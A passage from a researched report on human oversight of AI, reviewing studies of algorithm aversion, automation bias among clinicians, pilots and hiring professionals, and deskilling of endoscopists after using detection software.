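*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring *f* directly. It tested software for detecting a dangerous narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Independent experts first agreed on the diagnosis for 200 heart ultrasounds, 100 of which showed severe narrowing. The software flagged all 100, along with 18 of the 50 moderate cases. Five cardiologists then read every ultrasound twice, once with the software's output and once without, in rounds at least four weeks apart.

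The cardiologists recognised 79.4% of the severe cases on their own and 83.8% with the software, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. The software was right about every severe case, so cardiologists introduced an error each time they rejected its answer on one. For those cases, *f* was 16.2%. Rejecting the software's answer could have helped only with the 18 moderate cases it had flagged.

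Most of the cardiologists' errors concerned a form of the disease in which the pressure difference across the valve is deceptively low. They recognised 66.4% of these cases alone and 71.7% with the software, which also cut the average reading time from about six minutes to four and a half. The software's maker, Echo IQ, sponsored the study and employs one of the researchers, which is a reason to treat the perfect score with care. But these ties would hardly explain why the cardiologists failed to benefit.

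Results with language models are more mixed. An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues found that physicians who used a language model did significantly worse than the model alone. Everett and colleagues thought a better way of working together might help, so they instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the clinician's and comment on the disagreements. In their test on written cases, 70 clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw it first.

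Everett and colleagues give the AI's score alone as 87% in one part of the paper and 90% in another, and neither is significantly higher than the clinicians' scores with AI. They therefore removed most of the loss seen in the earlier trial, but they did not show that the doctors improved on the AI's accuracy. Among clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw it and fell in 8%.

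Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors drew on evidence like this in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. They argued, Medical Economics reports, that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who checks its work is likely to make the results worse. They expect AI to be ready to do some clinical tasks alone by 2030. Two of them have a financial interest, since Neal Khosla runs Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

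The arithmetic supports their conditional claim, as long as all errors are equally harmful. It is less clear that the condition already holds in clinics. Most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and in one comparison they cite, doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that clinicians working with AI did not always beat AI alone, but described the evidence as highly uncertain. They reported factual error rates of roughly 26% to 36% in documents that clinicians produced with language models, which suggests there is still plenty to correct.

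### Algorithm aversion

A cardiologist may reject a correct diagnosis from a system that is better at the task than she is. One cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject machine advice even when one knows it is more accurate. *Human aversion* (2025) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, which showed that people judge an algorithm harshly for errors that they forgive in a human. A reviewer who has seen the machine fail once may then distrust it in the many cases where it is right.

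Algorithm aversion is common but not universal. Emanuel and his co-authors estimate that it appears in roughly 75% of studies on the subject. Some experiments have found the reverse, algorithm appreciation, in which people follow advice more readily when they think it comes from an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion is often stronger among experts in the field. This is awkward because organisations usually choose experts as reviewers.

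An averse reviewer overrides more of the machine's outputs, so she catches more errors but also spoils more right answers. The same aversion does more harm as the machine improves. Suppose it adds ten percentage points to both *d* and *f*. Final accuracy then drops by two points if the machine is right 60% of the time, and by 9.8 points if it is right 99% of the time.

The cardiologists may have had other reasons. Playford and colleagues suspect long-standing reporting habits, and point to one of the five, certified for more than five years, who read the scans faster with the software but no more accurately. The cardiologists also didn't know that the software would get every severe case right, so some of what looks like aversion in hindsight may have been ordinary caution about a new product.

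### Overseers and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers would resist a discriminatory AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional acted as an employer or a lender and chose between two applicants in each of 12 pairs.

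The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition tasks and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well at the addition or repaid more. Some professionals decided alone. Others received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

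The professionals followed both AIs equally often. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against both women and Italians. The fair AI did not remove the nationality bias, and the professionals' own preferences continued to affect their choices whichever AI they had.

The professionals chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time even when the AI's grades clearly favoured one side, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore diagnosed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias (trusting the machine too much). The professionals' overrides depended little on whether the advice was good or bad, so they ignored much good advice and were still influenced by some bad advice. In interviews, participants put their company's interests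 ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override.

The stakes in the experiment were a few euros and the applicants were strangers on a screen, so a bank's own staff might take more care, or less. The experiment is still strong evidence against assuming that a person in the loop will filter out discrimination. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own account, recommends clear rules for overriding and continuous monitoring of outcomes, including data for decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases.

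The formula is also hard to apply to questions of fairness, because it assumes that someone can tell which outputs were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the company that builds a hiring system and the one that uses it may disagree about whether a selection was fair. Until they agree, neither can calculate *d* or *f*.

### Accuracy outside the test

Even where the right answer is clear, a test may give the wrong value for *a*. The heart software that found every severe case in the crossover study had found only 82.2% of severe cases in an earlier group of American patients. The crossover study left out examinations with poor images, and half of its cases were severe. If cardiologists still rejected 16.2% of the software's correct diagnoses in the American group, they would have to catch about 75% of its misses to find as many severe cases as the software would alone.

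Such drops are common. Toma and Yusupov cite a review of radiology systems in which most lost accuracy when researchers tried them on data from elsewhere. Some pneumonia detectors had learned to recognise features of a particular hospital instead of the disease. Many medical systems have never had a realistic test. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) reports a review of more than 500 studies, of which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used data from real patients.

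The evidence about reviewers has the same problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies. Most reported benefits from human-AI teams, but researchers had usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. A doctor who knows she is in an experiment may also override the AI more carefully than she would at the end of a shift.

Accuracy can also change after installation, when a hospital buys new scanners, begins to treat a different population, or receives an update from the supplier. The screen may look the same after such a change. Everett and colleagues list model updates as one possible reason GPT-4 scored slightly differently in their trial than in the earlier one with the same cases.

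Suppose a hospital drops human review because its machine is 99% accurate and the reviewer from the worked example was making the results worse. If new scanners then cut the machine's accuracy to 85%, the same reviewer would raise it to 88.25%. The hospital would have good reason to bring her back, but would learn this only by comparing the machine's outputs with what later happened to the patients.

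## Automation bias and how reviewers miss machine errors

If the hospital had instead kept its reviewer on through the good months, she would have spent them approving outputs that were almost always right, and she might have stopped looking closely by the time the new scanners arrived. This automation bias lowers *d*, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, and it can lower *d* the most when the machine has a good record.

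### How an error gets past a reviewer

Suppose a proper check takes two minutes. If the machine is wrong one time in five, a reviewer who checks everything will find an error for about every ten minutes of work. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, she will work more than three hours per error, and every check in between will confirm that the machine was right. With other work waiting, she has good reason to check less. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experimental studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) wrote that more accurate automation can increase the bias, because people who think a system is highly reliable often stop examining its outputs critically.

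The machine's output also affects what the reviewer sees when she does look. A doctor who reads "fracture, left wrist" before opening the X-ray will probably start with the left wrist and look for signs of a fracture. Psychologists call the influence of a first answer anchoring, and the search for evidence that supports it confirmation bias.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested 265 physicians on eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some physicians were told it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each physician received accurate advice on six cases and inaccurate advice on two. Inaccurate advice made their diagnoses much less accurate, whichever label it carried. Radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI worse than the advice labelled as human, yet it influenced their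 diagnoses just as much. Asking reviewers whether they trust a machine is therefore a poor way to measure how much they depend on it.

Reviewers may miss a machine's error even when the evidence against its answer is in plain view. They may not look at the evidence, may look without taking it in, or may take it in and decide that the machine knows better. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of mammogram reading, trainee radiologists explained why they revised their first readings after seeing the AI's. When they changed a mammogram's category, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and a similar number said they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. When they changed only their level of confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A trainee who becomes surer without looking at the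 image again has no new evidence beyond the AI's opinion, which she hasn't checked.

Once a reviewer approves a wrong output, it takes effect under her name. A colleague who handles the case later has less reason to question it, because the output and her approval look like two separate judgements that agree.

### Omission errors, commission errors and complacency

An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software left unmarked. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice despite evidence against it, as police have done in some arrests after a false facial-recognition match.

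Omission errors are harder to guard against than wrong recommendations, which at least give the reviewer something to check. To find a problem the machine missed, she has to keep searching as if working without it, which uses up much of the time the machine was supposed to save.

Complacency is checking too little because everything seems to be going well. A reviewer who approves 500 correct outputs without looking at them has been complacent but has made no errors. Romeo and Conti use "complacency" and "automation bias" interchangeably, but note that some researchers separate the two, while others think the same lapses of attention and judgement lie behind both. The difference matters because an organisation that counts only errors won't discover complacency until the machine fails.

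### The cockpit simulations

The research on automation bias began in aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had pilots of aircraft with electronic "glass" cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. Trying to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Mosier and colleagues found this link only in a later analysis, so it may mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more.

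When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer may therefore sincerely say she checked the other evidence when she did not.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a 1999 experiment that tested whether people would miss the same events without automation. Eighty undergraduates did a computer task modelled on flying. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

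Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none. Yet they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. People can evidently know that a machine makes mistakes and still not check it. Students who thought the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of its wrong instructions.

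The students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the gap between the two groups when the aid failed as cause for alarm about modern cockpits. Skitka's figures imply that the students with the aid gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. If their behaviour had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five.

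### An AI that gets worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied what happens when an AI system deteriorates. They called all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents (licensed but still supervised) and 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal after listening to them and seeing a visual display of each.

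The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its answers in advance. It classified nine of the first ten sounds correctly, then six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the final block, they also paired each sound with the display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The other half had to give their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. This second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making a reviewer record an independent judgement before seeing the machine's output.

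Participants followed the AI too little while it was accurate and too much once it had failed. Their average accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. The AI alone would have scored 90% in the first block. By the override formula, participants changed at least 9.5% of its correct outputs to wrong ones, even if they corrected none of its errors, since 90% × (1 − 0.095) = 81.45%. If they corrected all of its errors, that share rises to about 20.6%. In the last block every AI output was wrong, so participants' accuracy equals *d*, the share of the AI's errors they corrected. They rejected 58.33% of its answers and accepted the rest, while tossing a coin would have led them to reject 50%.

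The unaided accuracy of participants who answered first, without the AI, did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so lack of skill does not explain the decline. From the second block onwards, accuracy with the AI was below that unaided level, so some of these participants must have had the right answer and then given it up.

Participants' confidence in their unaided answers fell even though the answers were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate system began to doubt themselves instead of the system. This would explain why average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale between the first block and the last.

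Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline. Participants received no feedback on the right answer for each sound, so they had to detect the decline by noticing how often they disagreed with the AI. Many clinical reviewers are in the same position, at least until later test results arrive.

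Everyone in the experiment went through the blocks in the same order, so the order itself may have affected the results. In the last block the researchers changed two things at once, so it is impossible to say how much of the drop came from the mismatched displays. A real malfunction would usually be subtler than the experiment's fall to zero, and probably harder to notice.

### Wrong advice from language models and other systems

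Language models give a diagnosis in fluent prose, often with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Twenty-two physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

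Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

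Gaube and colleagues had suggested that showing AI advice only on request might reduce overreliance. The physicians in this trial were free to ignore the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted it. Being free to ignore it did not prevent the harm, though the trial did not test whether automatic advice would have caused more.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so part of the 14-point difference may come from the help the control group received rather than from harm done by the flawed advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

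Dratsch and colleagues tested how much experience protects a reviewer from automation bias. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to give the system a good reputation, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

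| Radiologists' experience | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. Gaube and colleagues similarly found that about 42% of internal and emergency medicine physicians gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong, compared with about 28% of radiologists. Experience made no difference in the heart-sound experiment, but that study had only 11 experienced doctors, from a range of specialties, so many may have had little practice at the task.

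The overall harm also depends on how often the machine is wrong. A 60-point drop in accuracy on wrong suggestions lowers overall accuracy by 18 points if 30% of suggestions are wrong, but by only 0.6 points if 1% are. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI. The researchers blamed automation bias for almost half of the remaining mistakes, or a little under 2% of all readings, which is much smaller than the 9.2-point gain from using AI.

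### Proposed cures

Cognitive forcing is appealing because a reviewer who has written down her own answer cannot have taken it from the machine. Schlicker and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021) and de Jong and colleagues (2025), who found that it could reduce overreliance. It did not help in Schlicker and colleagues' own experiment, where participants who answered first scored 52.08% in the last block, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 64.58%. Individual scores varied so much that this gap could be due to chance, although the pattern over all four blocks differed significantly between the groups. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first also scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's analysis first, but that AI was usually right, so following it did little harm.

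Part of the conflict may come from using one name for different procedures. De Jong and colleagues used partial explanations, which is not the same as asking for an answer in advance. Answering first also does not stop people from later abandoning their independent judgement, as some of the heart-sound participants did. The procedure would probably help more if a disagreement with the machine led to a further test or a second reader, instead of leaving the same person to choose between the two answers. Schlicker and colleagues point out that answering first takes longer but may help preserve diagnostic skill.

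Romeo and Conti conclude that explaining a system's output may make the system more acceptable to its users but often fails to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical can strengthen misplaced trust, and so can very simple ones, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. This is unsurprising, because a plausible explanation from the same machine gives the reviewer another reason to accept a wrong answer.

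Some studies have found that explanations help, which may depend on whether they make the answer easier to check. Both reviews link harder checking to more bias. BrainFacts also describes a hiring study in which people did better when they saw ratings of a candidate on several factors instead of a single overall score. Unlike a single score, separate ratings give a recruiter something to compare with the candidate's application.

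A machine could also display how certain its advice is. Gaube and colleagues thought this might help because the physicians in their study were less confident when they had followed wrong advice, so a low certainty rating might have persuaded them to look again. By contrast, in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a 2026 study, clinicians' confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy, even though they were right in 62.5% of cases when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40% when it did not. The developers plan to add certainty cues to the system.

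The best evidence for such cues comes from a trial of a behavioural nudge, a change in how information is presented that leaves people free to choose. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The treatment group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each case, they saw an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour, averaged from the ratings of three language models of different families. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

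Qazi and colleagues call this a nudge, but the traffic light also gave physicians new evidence about which recommendations were wrong. The result may not carry over fully to ordinary errors. Other models can probably spot an error planted by researchers more easily than one a language model makes by itself, because models may make the same mistakes. If all three models agreed with a mistake, the physician would see a reassuring colour beside it.

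The treatment group received both cues, so the trial cannot show which one worked. The heart-sound experiment gives some reason to favour the rating for each case, which can at least change when the AI gets something wrong. Participants in that experiment also knew the AI's general accuracy, and the 96% figure may have kept them trusting the AI after the figure stopped being true.

The EU's AI Act also calls for overseers to be aware of the bias, and training people about it has had partial success. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave the simulated flying task to 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told only that they could check the aid's instructions, others were told that they must, and a third group was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for students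 told they must check and 3.84 for those told they could. None of the training reduced omission errors, perhaps because students had no cue to start checking when the aid failed to announce an event.

Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference in that experiment. Adding a second crew member didn't either, although the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, which left them little time to watch the gauges. A second reviewer with a full workload might help just as little.

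The 20-hour course in the 2025 trial did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. Every physician had taken it, so the results do not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The course covered language models in general, while the students in Skitka's experiment learned about two specific errors just before they could make them. Such specific, timely training may work better, but the experiment did not measure how long the effect lasted.

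### Workload, time pressure and accountability

Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti cite found more automation bias when tasks were complex, workloads heavy and time short. The bias also appears when people have only one task, if it takes up most of their mental capacity. The difficulty of checking matters for the same reason. A dispatcher can compare an address with a map in a second even on a busy night, but a doctor who doubts a model's reading of a rare disease may need half an hour to check it, which she does not have.

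Accountability seems to help only when people already feel it. In the cockpit study, imposing it on pilots had no significant effect, and in the hiring study that BrainFacts describes, reminding people that the final decision was theirs did not help. Organisations that rely on a signature to make reviewers careful may settle who takes the blame, but these experiments give little reason to think that reviewers will check more.

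Reviewers can also rely on machines too little. This was the main problem among the hiring and lending professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues tested, who ignored much good advice. They were choosing between people, a task on which they had their own opinions, and they had not first seen the AI perform well. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, by contrast, saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. As a group, the heart-sound participants made both mistakes within a single session.

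### From the laboratory to daily work

Laboratory studies can show that wrong advice causes wrong decisions, because researchers control which advice is wrong. To get enough errors to measure, they have to make errors far more common than a hospital would tolerate. In the two language-model trials, half of the recommendations shown to some or all of the physicians contained errors. Errors may be much rarer in daily work, where a longer run of correct advice can make reviewers less watchful. Experiments may therefore underestimate how often reviewers miss an error when one occurs.

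Experiments may also overestimate automation bias. A participant usually has to choose an answer from the material in front of her, and no patient suffers if she is wrong. A doctor at work can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) looked at 854 patients in a clinical trial of software that reads ultrasound scans of the heart under stress. The software rejected 222 scans because of poor image quality. The software and the cardiologist both gave a clear verdict on 625 patients, and they disagreed on 113 of them, or 18%. In 77 of those cases, the cardiologist saw signs of disease where the software reported a low risk.

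These cardiologists were not just copying the software, but the figures do not show who was right or how often a cardiologist changed her mind to agree with it. Mahdavi and colleagues also surveyed 61 British consultant cardiologists about AI tools in general. In most responses, they treated a contradictory AI result as a reason to order more tests, look at the data again or seek a second opinion, rather than to defer. On average, they wanted to be 65% to 69% confident in their own diagnosis before disregarding the AI, and those with more confidence in AI tools wanted to be more certain.

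A survey can record only what doctors believe they would do, and those beliefs may be wrong, just as the pilots remembered cues that were never there. A better test would compare doctors' readings before and after they see the AI's output with what later happens to the patients. It would also have to run for months or years. Most of these experiments lasted a few hours at most, which is long enough for a reviewer to start trusting a machine but too short to show whether she can still do the task without it after years of relying on it.

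## How skills decline when machines do the work

A doctor who has used detection software for years may do badly without it because she has lost a skill. A younger colleague may do badly because she never learned the skill. A third doctor may overlook the same things the software does because she learned partly from it. All three could get the same poor score on a single test without the software, but they would need different remedies.

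To show that experts have lost a skill, researchers have to test the same people without the machine before they start using it and again later. They also need a comparison group that never used it, since performance can change for many other reasons. To show that trainees never acquired a skill, researchers have to compare how well people who learned with the machine and people who learned without it perform unaided, preferably after assigning them to the groups at random. To show that users have learned the machine's mistakes, researchers need more than an overall score. They have to find out which cases the machine gets wrong and check whether its users, working alone, fail on those cases more often than people who never used it.

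Bainbridge blamed lack of practice for the loss of skill in control rooms. *Ontological deskilling*, a 2026 paper on medical expertise, describes a similar explanation for the loss of skill among doctors. The best-known evidence fits the lack-of-practice explanation less well than one might expect.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

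In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The software marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. After installation, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors got used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

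The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

The doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, and they found eight cancers in the second period compared with six in the first. These numbers are too small to rule out that the doctors were missing growths that mattered.

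In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software on. This was about three points higher than their rate with it off, but lower than their rate before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of such software may exaggerate its benefit if the doctors in the unaided group also use it on other days. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critical summary for gastroenterologists, Zhou (2025) replies that this claim is hard to support without checking how each trial chose its doctors.

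### Did the software cause the fall?

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Zhou's main concern is that the two groups of patients differed. The later patients included more men, which should have raised detection, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences the researchers recorded, and they did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera. Doctors who hurry find less. Zhou also notes that the overall unaided detection rate, 25.7%, was well below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to doctors in the United States.

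Workload also changed, with diagnostic examinations rising from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found less. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Because the extra examinations partly replaced screening, total workload may have risen less than the number of diagnostic examinations did. The suspension is still a problem for the study, because patients from a waiting list may differ from those who came before.

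The fall was also uneven. The detection rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. On these figures, the women account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

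Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and asks whether the doctors had only changed their habits. The study's numbers support him. In the second period, the doctors did 648 of their 1,382 examinations, or 47%, without the software. They still had plenty of unaided practice, so if the software caused the fall, lapsed attention is a likelier reason than lack of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to such support become less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on.

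If a doctor misses an adenoma, the effect on the patient is the same whether the doctor has lost a skill or a habit. But the remedy depends on which was lost, because a habit may come back within days, while a lost skill needs retraining.

### The letters and the reply

The journal later published several letters about the study. In one with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to other parts. A doctor who no longer has to watch every frame for growths might spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors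 need if the software is missing or wrong.

This is possible, but the Polish data show no sign of a compensating gain. Detection with the software on was also somewhat lower than before its introduction, though the difference could be due to chance. The detection rate might not reflect improvements in other parts of the examination.

In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov discuss serrated polyps, flatter growths that can also lead to cancer and that the study left out of its detection rate. They write that AI has had little effect on finding these, and fear that doctors will start looking for the software's markings instead of polyps. A third correspondent, Kyle Lam, discusses the effect on less experienced doctors.

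In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the effect could be larger for serrated polyps and that there is little evidence on trainees. They say their study suggests hypotheses but does not support firm conclusions, and they call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Later colonoscopy studies

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a single Japanese centre for three years. The centre put detection software in half its examination rooms, so the doctors worked both with and without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of doctors at 53. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and kept a running tally of results for each group of doctors to see whether detection was improving.

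Doctors' unaided detection did not decline after the software arrived. Those who had previously found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations continued to improve in unaided examinations, while those below 25% showed no significant change. The software may not have caused the improvement, because doctors can get better over three years anyway. That learning could also have hidden some loss of skill.

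In a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that the Japanese doctors had found more cancers without the software than with it. They suggested that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team reports 31 cancers without the software and 16 with it, and attributes the gap to small numbers and unrecorded differences between patients. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors are unlikely to have overlooked them because of a box on the screen. The dispute still shows why skill should not be judged by the adenoma detection rate alone, since a doctor can raise it by finding many tiny growths.

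*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, comes closest to replicating the Polish study. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The trial's percentages are the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

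| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing might explain why the two studies differ. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm may therefore fade once the software is gone, which again fits a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

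The Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss, because the statistical uncertainty still allows a fall of roughly five points among the experienced doctors. The software also had no measurable effect on their detection while they used it. If they paid it little attention, they were less likely to come to depend on it.

### Trainees and the software's blind spots

Warnings about trainees are easier to find than measurements. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, a 2026 commentary, cites the concern that doctors who rely on AI early in their careers will never acquire essential skills. It classes its own evidence as Level V, the grade for expert opinion.

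One study that did measure trainees found the opposite. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three Polish doctors who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it. All six had to complete at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In the first 1,000 examinations each doctor did afterwards without AI, those trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others.

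They also found more of the flat lesions that worried Levartovsky and Kopylov, in 12.5% of patients compared with 7.1%. If they had picked up the software's blind spots, they should have been worse at finding the growths it helps least to detect. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training taught them to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. They took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of examinations.

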